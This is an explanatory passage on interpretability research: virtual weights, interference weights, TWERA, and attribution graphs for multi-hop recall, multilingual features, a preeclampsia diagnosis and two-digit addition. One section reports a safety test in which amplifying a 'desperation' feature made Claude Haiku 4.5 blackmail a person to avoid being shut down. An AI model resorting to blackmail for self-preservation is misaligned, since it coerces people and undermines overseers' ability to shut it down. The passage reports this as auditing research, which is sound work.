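Given activating text and promoted tokens, Opus 4.7 did only slightly better than chance. Goel and colleagues had chosen features whose descriptions looked alike, so this result does not mean that standard descriptions are nearly useless in general. The comparison between conditions is more informative. Adding promoted tokens to the activating text improved the score by 0.011, while adding downstream features improved it by 0.076. Even with all three kinds of information, the correct feature ranked on average between second and third out of five.

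The sample contained only ten groups. Each condition included 60 to 100 rankings, but repeated rankings of the same features are not independent. If every group counts equally, moving the correct feature from last to first place in one group would improve the average by 0.1, more than the 0.076 gained from downstream features. Goel and colleagues give no confidence intervals. They call the improvement modest and ask readers to treat the work like preliminary results shared by a colleague at a lab meeting.

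### Features for "desperation" in a blackmail test

Goel and colleagues also applied the method to a safety test of Claude Haiku 4.5. An AI assistant learns that it will be shut down and that the person responsible is having an affair, which gives it material for blackmail. Haiku 4.5 generally recognises the scenario as a test and refuses to take part. The researchers wanted to know whether amplifying a feature related to desperation would make the model blackmail the person.

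Several candidate features had similar activating text and promoted tokens. Most had downstream features about discussing desperation, but one had downstream features about experiencing it and acting on it. Amplifying that one made the model resort to blackmail, while amplifying the others had no effect. An auditor with limited time could use a list of downstream features to decide which candidates to test or monitor first.

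This is only one successful example. As with the Golden Gate Bridge feature, amplifying a feature shows what it can cause, but not what it does without steering. The grass experiment gave stronger evidence of what a feature normally does, because suppressing Feature B changed an answer the model had given without steering.

### Why virtual weights need filtering

The downstream lists come from virtual weights. A CLT feature writes to several layers, so its virtual weight onto a later feature adds up everything it writes before the later feature reads:

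V(s→t) = eₜ · Σₗ dₛₗ

As in the formula for a graph's edges, dₛₗ is the direction the source writes at layer l, and eₜ is the direction the target reads.

Many virtual weights are a side effect of superposition. Suppose a model stores five features in two dimensions, with their directions evenly spaced 72 degrees apart. If each feature should connect only to itself, the weights between different features should be zero. But the dot product of two neighbouring directions of length 1 is cos 72°, about 0.31, and the dot product of two non-neighbouring directions is cos 144°, about −0.81. Researchers call these unwanted connections interference weights, and the model cannot remove them without dropping some of the features.

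In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) found such pentagons in small networks trained to copy their input through a layer with fewer dimensions than features. They also trained two networks that differed only in their random seed, each with 100 features in 20 dimensions. The weights needed for copying were clearly positive in both networks, but the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. In a network with a more complicated task, useful weights and interference weights overlapped in size, so no cut-off could separate them.

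Large language models also seem to have interference weights. Ameisen and colleagues sampled 1,000 features from the CLT of their 18-layer model and checked their connections on about 150 million tokens of text. Even among positive weights above the 99.9999th percentile, a significant proportion joined features that were never active together. This isn't conclusive, since the features might be active together on other text.

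### Expected residual attribution and TWERA

One way to avoid interference weights is to consider only features that are active on a narrow task, as Ameisen and colleagues did for addition. Another is to multiply each virtual weight by a measure of how much the two features are active together. Expected residual attribution (ERA) is

ERA(s→t) = E[aₛ · 1(aₜ > 0)] × V(s→t)

where aₛ and aₜ are the activations of the source and target, E is an average over the tokens of a large body of text, and 1(aₜ > 0) equals 1 when the target is active and 0 otherwise. ERA is the average contribution that the source makes to an active target through the residual stream. Weak activations are often polysemantic, so Ameisen and colleagues prefer a version that gives more weight to tokens on which the target is strongly active. They call it target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA):

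TWERA(s→t) = (E[aₛ aₜ] / E[aₜ]) × V(s→t)

The fraction is the source's average activation, weighted by how active the target is. To see how the measures differ, suppose that in a text of 1,000 tokens, a source feature has an activation of 4 on ten tokens and is off on the rest. Three possible targets have an activation of 5 whenever they are active.

| Target | Virtual weight | Active tokens | Tokens shared with the source | ERA | TWERA |
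|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.5 | 20 | 8 | 0.016 | 0.8 |
| Q | 0.25 | 10 | 10 | 0.010 | 1.0 |
| R | 2 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Target R has the largest virtual weight, but it is never active at the same time as the source, so its ERA and TWERA are both zero. P has the highest ERA, but Q has the highest TWERA because the source is active every time Q is, even though Q's virtual weight is half of P's.

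Q's position also illustrates a weakness of TWERA. Ameisen and colleagues found many extremely small virtual weights with high TWERA values, so the measure not only removes interference but also changes which of the other connections seem important. It may favour features that occur in the same kind of text. In the ranking test, Opus 4.7 may therefore have benefited from learning which features are active alongside each candidate, rather than which ones the candidate affects. The results cannot separate these explanations because no condition listed features by joint activity alone or by virtual weight alone.

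TWERA is also a poor measure of inhibition. If a source reliably switches its target off, the two are never active together, and TWERA is zero despite a large negative virtual weight. A feature that works mainly by suppressing other features could therefore have a misleading downstream list.

Because TWERA uses averages over a body of text, its values also depend on which text the researcher chooses. *Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) raises this objection and proposes WeightLens, a method that needs no dataset. WeightLens keeps only connections whose virtual weights are statistical outliers and uses them to find tokens that might activate a feature. It then runs each token through the model and discards those that fail to activate the feature. For features that respond to particular tokens regardless of context, *Circuit Insights* reports descriptions at least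 as good as those from existing methods. This is evidence from outside Anthropic that connections can help describe features. But WeightLens has no similar check for the tokens a feature promotes, which may also include interference.

### Interference weights in a one-layer model

Features that are never active together give only indirect evidence of interference. For direct evidence, researchers have to remove individual weights and measure whether the model gets better or worse, which takes a lot of computation in a large model. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) did this for samples of weights in a one-layer transformer with about 2.9 million parameters. They replaced its MLP with a transcoder of 4,096 features and wrote out every virtual weight between tokens, positions, features and outputs. There were about 331 million of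 these weights, over 100 times the number of parameters in the model.

They defined two quantities for each weight. Its effectiveness is an estimate of how much the model's output probabilities would change, on average, without the weight. Its helpfulness is the average rise in the model's loss when the weight is removed, so a weight with negative helpfulness makes predictions worse.

In one of their examples, the model has to predict "E" after the token "IN" in the word "ACETYLCHOLINE". The largest virtual weight from "IN" directly to an output token promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text, so whenever this weight affects the prediction, it makes the prediction worse. Its effectiveness is about a thousandth that of the most effective weights from "IN", because other parts of the model usually outweigh it. When Turner and colleagues sorted the weights by effectiveness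 instead of size, "utions" fell far down the list and "E" rose to second place, behind "T", which follows "IN" more often.

Some large virtual weights are helpful. A feature for Chinese text, for example, had its largest weights onto pieces of Chinese characters. But a feature for word endings in French and other European languages had its largest weights onto Arabic script. Across the model, helpful and harmful weights occurred at every size, so a researcher cannot tell from a weight's size whether it helps the model.

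Effectiveness was a better guide. The most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful, and in each part of the model the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. At moderate effectiveness, however, helpful and harmful weights were mixed. Turner and colleagues regard ERA and TWERA as approximations of effectiveness that take less computation, and found that a modified version of ERA gave similar results. This supports using such measures to find a feature's most important connections, but gives less reason to trust the lower entries on a list. The evidence also comes from a single-layer model, where features act directly on the output, while the features in the "green" example act on other features in a much deeper model.

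Removing interference still left even this tiny model hard to read. Turner and colleagues could delete the least effective 70 per cent of the virtual weights while raising the loss by only about 0.01, from 3.38. But almost half of the weights in a random sample were helpful on average. They estimate that keeping 90 per cent of the total helpfulness would require 2.4 per cent of the weights, or about 8 million, which is nearly three times the number of parameters in the original model. They suspect that a better method of scoring weights would not solve this, and that researchers need a different way of dividing the model into parts.

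### What a graph of one prompt would add

All these measures describe connections in general. Feature A has the same TWERA list for the grass question as for the hex question, although it affects only the answer to the hex question. Opus 4.7 had to read the prompt and guess which connections were in use. An attribution graph would instead show how much each connection contributed on that prompt. If the hex-code features are off when the model answers the grass question, the graph has no edges from Feature A to them. If Feature B contributes to the answer through the "say green" feature, the graph shows how strongly Feature B excites that feature and how much that feature raises the logit for "Green".

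TWERA measures only a single step through the residual stream at one token position. A graph would also include routes through attention heads and through several features in turn. The "green" features are active on a token of the prompt, so unless the model writes its answer immediately after that token, their influence has to pass through an attention head to reach the answer.

Attention matters for a feature's inputs too. Golimblevskaia and colleagues describe a feature that is active when a text refers to something it has already mentioned. The activating text shows where the feature is active, but the activity depends on the earlier mention. Their second method, CircuitLens, traces the feature's input through attention heads on each passage and keeps only the tokens that contributed. Because those tokens differ between passages, virtual weights alone could not identify them.

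Graphs also avoid most interference weights, which is the main reason Olah and colleagues give for studying graphs. A connection between two features that are never active together does not appear in any graph. But if an interference weight joins two features that are both active on the prompt, it affects that run, and the graph correctly includes it. The edge shows the size of the effect but not whether the connection usually helps the model.

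Goel and colleagues did not give Opus 4.7 a graph in any of the four conditions, so their test does not show how much better it would have done with one. Researchers can compute a downstream list once for each feature and reuse it on any prompt, but they have to build a new graph for each prompt. Goel and colleagues suggest adding downstream features to automatically generated feature descriptions, which would give researchers some information about connections before they trace a circuit.

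## Unspoken intermediate steps: the capital of the state containing Dallas

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". A person would probably first work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas. The prompt does not mention Texas, and the model writes nothing before "Austin". It may have taken the same two steps internally, or it may have learned from its training text that "Austin" tends to follow "capital" and "Dallas", which would let it answer without using Texas. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, built an attribution graph of this prompt to find out which explanation was right.

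### What a list of features would show

Features for Dallas, states, capitals, Texas and saying "Austin" are all active on the prompt, but this list doesn't show whether the model went from Dallas to Texas to Austin. Features for Texas would probably be active on most text about Dallas, including text that has nothing to do with state capitals, so a model that had memorised the answer could have the same active features. Similarly, the list of features for the Kobe Bryant prompt didn't show whether the model used California as an intermediate step.

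The features are also harder to label than such a list suggests. Lindsey and colleagues found several features for Texas rather than one, each for a different Texas-related context and none specific to Dallas or Austin, and grouped them into a "Texas" supernode. They put another feature in a "say Austin" supernode because "Austin" is the token it promotes most strongly, although it is active on text about landmarks in central Texas. They put a third in a "say a capital" supernode because it is often active just before the name of a country's capital, although the tokens it directly promotes seem unrelated to one another.

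### Earlier tests for a hidden step

Researchers had looked for hidden steps of this kind before attribution graphs existed. Whether a model uses such steps matters in practice for correcting its knowledge. If it combines two facts to reach an answer, correcting one fact should also correct the answers that depend on it, but if it has stored the combined answer separately, the old answer may remain.

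Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, tested Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters on 45,595 two-step prompts. One of their examples is "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". The prompt doesn't name the singer, Stevie Wonder, whom they call the bridge entity.

To test the first step, the researchers took the model's internal vector at the end of "the singer of 'Superstition'" and multiplied it by the unembedding matrix, as if it were the model's final vector, to get a score for the first token of Stevie Wonder's name. This technique is one of several "lens" methods that read out intermediate concepts without a graph. They then compared that score with the same token's score when the prompt was about the singer of "Thriller". Across such pairs, the prompt that referred to the name being scored had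 the higher score in about 70 per cent of cases, where chance would give 50 per cent.

For the second step, they changed the vector to raise the score and checked whether the model's predictions moved closer to its predictions for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". This happened in about 60 per cent of cases. Both tests succeeded in about 40 per cent of cases, compared with 25 per cent by chance. Results varied widely between kinds of question. The prompts covered 52 combinations of facts, such as the mother of a song's singer, and for up to 23 per cent of these combinations both tests succeeded on more than 80 per cent of prompts. Larger models did better on the first step but not on the second.

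*Hopping Too Late* (2024) found that the lower layers resolve the first step and the middle-to-upper layers resolve the second. It also introduced back-patching, which copies a vector from a later layer into an earlier one and lets the model continue from there. This significantly improved performance on questions the models had answered incorrectly, although only some choices of layers gave the right answer. One explanation is that a model sometimes identifies the bridge entity after the layers that could use it have already run.

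### The two-step path and the shortcut

In the Dallas graph, the "Dallas" features activate the "Texas" features, with some help from features for the word "state". Separately, the "capital" features activate the "say a capital" features. The "Texas" and "say a capital" features then both promote "Austin", partly through direct edges to the output and partly through the "say Austin" features. Another edge runs straight from "Dallas" to "say Austin", bypassing Texas. The graph contains both a two-step path and a shortcut, so both explanations are partly right.

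These paths describe the local replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested them in Claude 3.5 Haiku itself. They labelled and grouped the features before measuring any effects, then suppressed one supernode at a time by setting its features to −2 times their normal activation. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but left "say a capital" largely unaffected. According to *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, the most likely answers became two other state capitals, Albany (34 per cent) and Sacramento (33 per cent).

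Suppressing "capital", by contrast, weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but left "Texas" largely unchanged, and "Texas" became the most likely next word. Suppressing "say a capital" also made "Texas" the most likely next word. So the place and the request for a capital follow separate paths until late in the calculation, and without the request the model predicts the intermediate result. Suppressing the features for "state" lowered the probability of "Austin" only from 98 to 91 per cent.

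### Replacing Texas with other places

If the model uses Texas to find Austin, replacing Texas with another state should produce that state's capital. Lindsey and colleagues built a graph for the same question about Oakland, which the model answers using "California" features. They then suppressed the "Texas" features on the Dallas prompt and activated the "California" ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". They repeated the experiment with four other places, each time taking the features from a similar prompt about a city there. The strengths in the table are multiples of each feature's activation on the prompt it came from.

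| Replacement for Texas | City in the source prompt | Strength | Most likely answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Oakland | 2 | Sacramento | 97% |
| Georgia | Savannah | 2 | Atlanta | 78% |
| British Columbia | Vancouver | 8 | Victoria | 92% |
| China | Shanghai | 8 | Beijing | 66% |
| Byzantine Empire | Thessaloniki | 8 | Constantinople | 93% |

The answers Sacramento and Victoria suggest that the model combined the new place with the request for a capital. If it had only associated each place with its best-known city, it would more likely have answered Los Angeles and Vancouver. Such an association could explain Atlanta and Constantinople, which are the cities people most associate with Georgia and the Byzantine Empire.

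Swapping in places outside the United States took four times the strength needed for the two states. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the features for these places fit less naturally into a circuit that was handling a question about a state. The California swap is better evidence because it needed less strength and produced a nearly certain answer.

None of the swaps measures how much the original answer depended on Texas rather than on the shortcut. Suppose "Texas" normally adds 3 to the input of a "say Austin" feature and the shortcut adds 1. Setting "Texas" to zero would leave an input of 1, and the feature might stay active. Setting it to −2 times its normal value would change its contribution to −6, which would outweigh the shortcut and switch the feature off. The swaps show that Texas can determine the answer even with the shortcut in place, but they may overstate how much it normally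 contributes.

Unlike the earlier studies, the graph did not require researchers to guess the intermediate step. Yang and colleagues had to name Stevie Wonder before they could look for him. Lindsey and colleagues traced the influences on "Austin" backwards and found the Texas features, the separate "capital" path and the shortcut. Yang and colleagues deliberately looked for two-step paths even where another path might have mattered more, so they could not tell from their scores what else contributed to an answer. But they could estimate how common the two-step path was, which is impossible from a single graph.

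### One hundred capitals in an open model

Grouping the features of a single graph by hand can take a researcher one to two hours, according to *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* by Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026). They had a language model, GPT-5 mini, describe each feature and then sort the descriptions into supernodes, for about five cents per graph. They built graphs for 100 questions like the one about Dallas, using per-layer transcoders and the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2. The intermediate step was a US state in half of the questions and a country in the other half.

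GPT-5 mini found a supernode for the intermediate step in 97 of the 100 graphs. Patel and colleagues checked the other three themselves and found that two contained suitable features that GPT-5 mini had failed to group, and one contained none. After pruning, each graph kept only its 40 to 80 most influential nodes, so features for the right state or country were nearly always among the main influences on Gemma's prediction.

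They also tested these supernodes in the model. Setting them to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer, and doubling them raised it. These changes are much milder than those in the Haiku experiments, so they are better evidence that the intermediate step contributes in ordinary use. The effects also appeared on questions that Gemma had answered incorrectly, apparently because it had represented the right state or country too weakly or too late to produce the right capital. That would fit the back-patching results in *Hopping Too Late*.

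The 97 per cent figure is compatible with the 40 per cent that Yang and colleagues found. It counts graphs that contain the intermediate step, so it is closer to their test of the first step than to their test of both steps. Questions about capitals are also easy and common, whereas Yang and colleagues covered 52 combinations of facts. They also examined the bridge entity at only one token position and expected the real path to involve more layers and tokens, so their figure may be too low. Gemma may not have relied mainly on the two-step path in all 97 cases, because a graph can contain both an intermediate step and a shortcut, as Haiku's does.

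GPT-5 mini's input included each question and Gemma's three most likely answers, so it could have inferred which state or country to look for. The interventions partly guard against this, because a wrongly chosen group would probably not have the predicted effect so consistently. Patel and colleagues also repeated the task with Gemma's neurons instead of transcoder features.

Researchers can also check the labels by varying the prompt. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* uses the Dallas prompt and a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) with about 2.5 million features for the same Gemma model. A language model identifies the main concepts in the prompt and writes four or five new prompts with similar wording but different places or other details. The method groups features by how they respond to these prompts. The comparison is more controlled than one based on the general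 text that activates a feature most strongly, because the prompts differ mainly in the concept under study.

### One question in three languages

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Each time, it gave a word for "large" in the same language. The three graphs have a similar structure. Features for smallness and for opposites are active in all three languages and lead to features that promote words for "large" in any language. Other features detect the language of the text, for example from an opening quotation mark in French, and promote the word in that language.

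Feature inspection can show that a feature responds to several languages, but Lindsey and colleagues found that here too a feature could be active without much influence on the answer. Of the 27 features in their multilingual supernodes, 20 were active on all three prompts but only 10 appeared in all three pruned graphs, so the three answers depended on partly different features.

The graphs suggest that the model handles the operation (finding an opposite), the operand ("small") and the output language separately. Lindsey and colleagues tested this by changing one part at a time:

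- To change the operation, they replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms, which they had taken from an English prompt. Haiku answered with "little" in English, and the French and Chinese answers became words for "tiny".
- To change the operand, they replaced the size features on "small" with temperature features from an English prompt about "hot". The answers became words for "cold" in all three languages.
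- To change the language, they replaced the features that identify it. The English prompt then received a Chinese answer, the Chinese prompt a French one and the French prompt an English one, all of them words for "large".

The first two experiments give good evidence of shared mechanisms, because features from an English prompt had the right effect in French and Chinese. The operand swap is the most convincing of the three because it needed only 1.5 times the activation that the "hot" features had on their own prompt, whereas the other two used 6 times the normal activation. It also shows how a graph can help researchers choose features. Many features seemed to be active simply on the words "small" and "hot", and Lindsey and colleagues chose the size and temperature features because they had the most influence on the answer.

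The swaps show that the features for opposites matter, but the graphs leave out the central step of how those features produce the opposite. The features seem to turn "small" into "large" by changing where attention heads attend, which an attribution graph cannot show. Lindsey and colleagues call this a kind of counterexample that demonstrates a weakness of their method.

The graphs also provide evidence on the disputed question of whether multilingual models "think in English". Haiku's middle layers use features shared between languages, but English seems to be the default output. The multilingual features for "large" often have stronger direct effects on the English words than on the French or Chinese ones. The feature for an English quotation mark has a weak and mixed direct effect on "say large" in English, and works mainly by suppressing features that would suppress the English word.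 A list of the tokens a feature promotes would miss this indirect effect.

Lindsey and colleagues checked whether the pattern was more general by tracing three more questions in each language: the colour of aubergines, the capital of Peru and the chemical symbol for gold. The important multilingual features made up 0.8 to 2.6 per cent of the nodes in these graphs, but 10 to 58 per cent of the paths went through them. In a broader test without graphs, the researchers translated paragraphs on many topics and measured how many features were active on both versions. The overlap was greatest in the middle layers. It was also larger in Haiku than in the smaller 18-layer model, especially between Chinese and the two European languages.

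### Shared features in smaller multilingual models

Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) studied the same question outside Anthropic in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*. They trained small models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, varying the share of English from 20 to 90 per cent. Some had 12 layers and learned from web text, while others had 4 layers and learned from simple stories. They trained CLTs for these models and examined the 1-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2.

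To measure how multilingual a feature is, they counted the text samples in each language on which it was active. If p₁ to p₅ are the five languages' shares of these samples, the feature's score is

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + p₅ log p₅) / log 5

A feature that is active in only one language scores 0, and one that is equally active in all five scores 1. A feature that is active equally often in two languages and never in the others scores log 2 / log 5, or about 0.43.

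In the 12-layer models and in Llama, the average score was low in the early layers, high in the middle and lower again towards the end, which agrees with the results for Haiku. A 12-layer model trained without any English had the same pattern, so shared features do not require English as an intermediate language. The score alone is limited evidence of shared meaning, since a feature for numerals would also be active in every language. But attribution graphs showed a similar pattern, with multilingual groups of features in the middle layers and mostly language-specific groups at either end.

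In the 4-layer model, however, all layers had similar scores, which suggests that a model needs a certain depth to develop separate shared and language-specific stages. Circuits for some function words, such as articles, remained largely language-specific even in the larger models. Arabic was also difficult because the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, often broke Arabic words into small fragments, so the first layers had to reassemble the words before the model could connect them to shared concepts.

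Harrasse and colleagues describe the shared space as an architectural property that does not depend on a dominant language. Their other results suggest that training data still affects it, since the overlap between English features and those of the other languages rose from 77 to 84 per cent as the share of English increased.

They also tried to change the output language. In their models, the output language depended mainly on a few features in the last layers, some of which were active on more than half of all tokens in their language. Switching off one language's features and adding another's made the right word in the new language much more likely, but making it the most likely word usually required changing additional features or searching for the right strength. Features in early layers that indicate the output language, like those for quotation marks in Haiku, appeared only in some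 contexts. The separation between language and meaning therefore seems fairly general, while the mechanism that selects the output language differs between models.

### A diagnosis before the model writes it

A medical example from Lindsey and colleagues also contains an unspoken step, but several pieces of evidence lead to it. The prompt describes a woman who is 30 weeks pregnant and has severe pain in the upper right of her abdomen, a mild headache and nausea. Her blood pressure is high and her liver enzymes are slightly raised. The user asks which other symptom to ask about if they can ask about only one. Haiku's most likely answers are visual disturbances and proteinuria (protein in the urine). Both are signs of preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy involving high blood pressure.

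Features that are normally most active on the word "preeclampsia" were active before Haiku answered, even though the prompt does not contain the word and Haiku names the condition only later, when it explains its answer. Feature inspection could have revealed this activity, but not whether the model used the diagnosis to choose its question or simply associated the listed symptoms with the condition.

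In the graph, features for the patient's condition activate features for preeclampsia, which then activate features for further symptoms, including the two likely answers. Pregnancy contributes by far the most, followed by blood pressure, while the pain, headache and liver results contribute less. The graph also contains a weaker alternative diagnosis, a disorder of the gallbladder or bile ducts.

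Lindsey and colleagues tested this account by suppressing the preeclampsia features. The features for other preeclampsia symptoms switched off, and the most likely answer became a question about decreased appetite, a common symptom of gallbladder disease. This change is informative because gallbladder disease was the alternative diagnosis in the original graph. If the suppression had only disrupted the model, there would be no particular reason for that symptom to appear.

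This patient has textbook symptoms, but other cases produced less orderly graphs. In one, a man has become increasingly tired and short of breath, and his ankles swell by evening. Haiku's output is a suggestion to ask about chest pain. Its features for heart failure receive input from the swelling and breathlessness, as expected. But features for acute coronary syndrome, a sudden reduction in blood flow to the heart, also promote the answer, and they receive only weak input from the symptoms. Asking about chest pain would be a good way to tell the two conditions apart. Lindsey and colleagues could not determine from the graph whether that was why the model produced this answer, or whether the danger of acute coronary syndrome had influenced it.

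## Adding 36 and 59: parallel paths to one answer

Ameisen and colleagues ran Claude 3.5 Haiku on all 10,000 problems that add two numbers from 0 to 99 and recorded when each feature was active. Researchers can never check the label of a preeclampsia feature this fully, because nobody can list every text on which the feature ought to be active. Ameisen and colleagues then traced one addition problem, "calc: 36+59=", which Haiku completes with "95".

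Haiku answers all 10,000 problems correctly. The 18-layer research model gets 98.6 per cent right, with similar but less precise features. The prompts use the prefix "calc:" because this smaller model does much better with it. The graph fits neither memorising every answer nor the method taught in schools, which adds the last digits, carries a 1 if necessary and then adds the tens, though a model could reach such accuracy either way.

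### Operand plots

An operand plot is a grid of 100 by 100 cells, one for each problem a + b. The shade of a cell shows how active a feature is on the equals sign of that problem. Ameisen and colleagues took the idea from *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* by Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), who had drawn similar plots for neurons. Different rules produce different shapes:

| The feature is active when | Shape in the operand plot |
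|---|---|
| the second number ends in 9 | ten evenly spaced parallel lines |
| the second number is near 59 | one broad stripe |
| the first number ends in 6 and the second in 9 | a grid of 100 separate points |
| the first number is near 36 and the second near 60 | a single patch |
| the sum ends in 5 | evenly spaced diagonal lines |
| the sum is near 92 | one diagonal band |

Diagonals appear only when a feature responds to the sum, so a researcher can quickly distinguish such features from those that respond to the two numbers themselves. The plot shows the feature's activity on all 10,000 problems, whereas a collection of activating text shows only a sample of its activity.

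### Three paths to 95

In the graph, some features respond to the last digit of each number, some to its exact value, and some to its rough size. These features lead to three parallel paths.

One path handles the last digit. Features for numbers ending in 6 and numbers ending in 9 activate a lookup feature for problems that add one to the other. This feature works like an entry in a memorised addition table, and it activates features for sums ending in 5. A second path estimates the rough size of the sum. Its lookup feature, for adding something near 36 to something near 60, activates features for sums near 92. A third path estimates the size more precisely. Together, the paths activate features for sums ending in 95, which promote the answer.

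The last digit and the rough size can together determine the answer, though neither is enough alone. If the size features favour the numbers from 88 to 97, for example, only 95 ends in 5. The size path estimates the whole sum, including the extra ten from 6 + 9, so the model does not need to carry a 1 from the last digits to the tens. Ameisen and colleagues found almost no features that represented the full answer before the very last layers.

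### Why the model needs a lookup step

It may seem wasteful to have a feature for 6 plus 9 when the model could have one for sums ending in 5 and activate it directly. Ameisen and colleagues show that this is impossible in a single step. A feature's input is a sum of contributions. If u(a) is the contribution from the first number, v(b) the contribution from the second and c a constant, the input on the problem a + b is

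h(a, b) = u(a) + v(b) + c

Now suppose a feature is meant to detect sums of exactly 5, so it has to be active on 1 + 4 and on 2 + 3. Adding its inputs on these two problems gives

h(1, 4) + h(2, 3) = u(1) + v(4) + u(2) + v(3) + 2c = h(1, 3) + h(2, 4)

If both inputs on the left exceed the feature's threshold, their total is more than twice the threshold. The total on the right is the same, so at least one of those two inputs must also exceed the threshold. The feature is therefore also active on 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which sums to 5. Ameisen and colleagues call this the parallelogram constraint.

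Lookup features solve the problem by dividing the work into two steps. Suppose a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 each add 2 to a lookup feature's input, and its threshold is 3. The feature is active only when both are present. A feature in a later layer can add up the outputs of several lookup features and be active whenever any one of them is. The virtual weights, the connections that do not depend on the prompt, have this structure. Features that promote numbers ending in 5 receive input from lookup features for 6 plus 9, for 7 plus 8 and so on. To limit interference, Ameisen and colleagues kept only features active on at least 10 of the 10,000 problems, and most of the remaining connections made sense.

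The constraint does not apply to every model. In the Llama family, each MLP neuron roughly multiplies two sums of inputs instead of applying a threshold to one. If, for whole numbers a and b, one sum is a + b − 4.5 and the other is 5.5 − (a + b), both are positive only when a + b = 5, so a single neuron could detect that total without a lookup step. The features of an ordinary transcoder for such a model would still be subject to the constraint, so its lookup features might represent steps that the model never performs. This is less of a concern for Haiku, because Ameisen and colleagues attribute the constraint to the architecture of both the model and the CLT.

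### Suppressing one path at a time

To test the graph, Ameisen and colleagues suppressed one supernode at a time, as they had for the acronym. Suppressing the features for "ends in 6" also suppressed the lookup features for 6 plus 9 and the features for sums ending in 5 and in 95. The size path stayed mostly intact, including the features for sums near 92. Suppressing the rough-size features of the two numbers weakened the size path but didn't affect the last-digit path. These results are good evidence that the paths are separate, since the effect of suppressing a digit had to pass through the lookup features to reach the features for the sum.

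Haiku's answers are harder to explain. With "ends in 6" suppressed, it confidently answered 98. The first digit fits the graph, because the size path was still working. The 8 could come from adding 9 to itself, as if the remaining digit had replaced the missing one. By the same pattern, suppressing "ends in 9" should make the model add 6 to itself and answer 92, but it answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues advise interpreting such number patterns cautiously.

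The graph correctly predicts that the tens digit survives in both cases, but it does not predict which wrong last digit appears or explain why the model was so confident of 98. If Haiku had only lost the last digit, we would expect it to spread its guesses over several numbers near 92. However, the features were suppressed by setting them to negative values, which may push the model towards particular digits.

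Suppressing the lookup features for 6 plus 9 spread the answers over a range of about five numbers. Suppressing the features for sums ending in 95 spread them over a wider range, perhaps because the features for sums near 92 were still active.

Replacing a lookup feature is a more precise test than suppressing one, and researchers at Anthropic tried this on a prompt that did not look like arithmetic. The prompt ended in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, and Haiku had to predict the year. The journal published its first volume in 1960, so a volume's year is its number plus 1959, and volume 36 appeared in 1995. The lookup features for 6 plus 9 were active here too. When the researchers replaced them with features for 9 plus 9, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. The lookup account predicts this final digit, because 9 plus 9 ends in 8.

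### A lookup feature mistaken for a sum feature

In ordinary data, the texts that activated the lookup feature for 6 plus 9 included citations like this one and tables of astronomical observations and business costs. Somebody reading them would see little sign of a 6 and a 9 being added, but would notice that the next number tended to end in 5.

Ameisen and colleagues report that they made numerous mistakes when they labelled the addition features from such examples alone. In one case, they thought a lookup feature for 6 plus 9 represented sums ending in 5, because of the text that followed it. The feature also directly promotes numbers ending in 5, so both parts of a standard feature description, the examples and the promoted tokens, support the wrong label.

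An operand plot distinguishes a feature for sums ending in 5 from a lookup feature for 6 plus 9. Of the 10,000 problems, 1,000 have a sum that ends in 5, but only 200 of these add a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. On 47 + 48, for example, only the first feature should be active.

Features for approximate size were also hard to tell apart when they differed only in precision. Some features seemed to respond to a narrow set of numbers, but those numbers may just have been common in the text.

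Operand plots are a form of feature inspection, so here better inspection corrected worse inspection. The graph might have raised suspicions about the label, because the lookup feature receives input from features for single digits and passes it on to features for the sum. But a researcher who trusted the wrong label would have read this path as one sum feature activating another and missed the step in which the model combines the two digits. Outside arithmetic, researchers usually have no complete list of inputs to check a label against. Ameisen and colleagues ask how much worse their labels must be for the dozens of slightly different features connected with refusing a request.

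### A bag of heuristics

Other researchers have explained addition in open models without transcoders. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) divides most of this work into studies that find an algorithm and studies that find a collection of rules of thumb.

Nikankin and colleagues belong to the second camp. They studied two sizes of Llama 3, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. To find out which components mattered, they first replaced the activity of one component at a time with its activity on a different problem. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama, attention heads copied information about the numbers and the operator to the last token, where MLPs in the second half of the model produced the answer. About 200 neurons (1.5 per cent) in each of these layers were enough to get the answers right.

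Nikankin and colleagues matched 91 per cent of the important neurons to at least one simple rule. One neuron, for example, was active on subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and it promoted the numbers in that range. Each rule raises the logit of the correct answer slightly, and the combined effect of many rules makes that answer the output. When the researchers switched off all the neurons for one rule, accuracy on the problems it covered fell by an average of 29 percentage points from about 95 per cent, and it fell less on other problems. They conclude that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than memorising whole problems or following a robust algorithm.

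In the graph of Haiku, the features for the two numbers and for their sum resemble the rules that Nikankin and colleagues found, and many of these features promote likely answers directly. Nikankin and colleagues describe an unordered collection of rules, whereas the graph also shows how they connect. The lookup features activate the sum features, which activate more precise ones. Ameisen and colleagues call this a "graph of heuristics".

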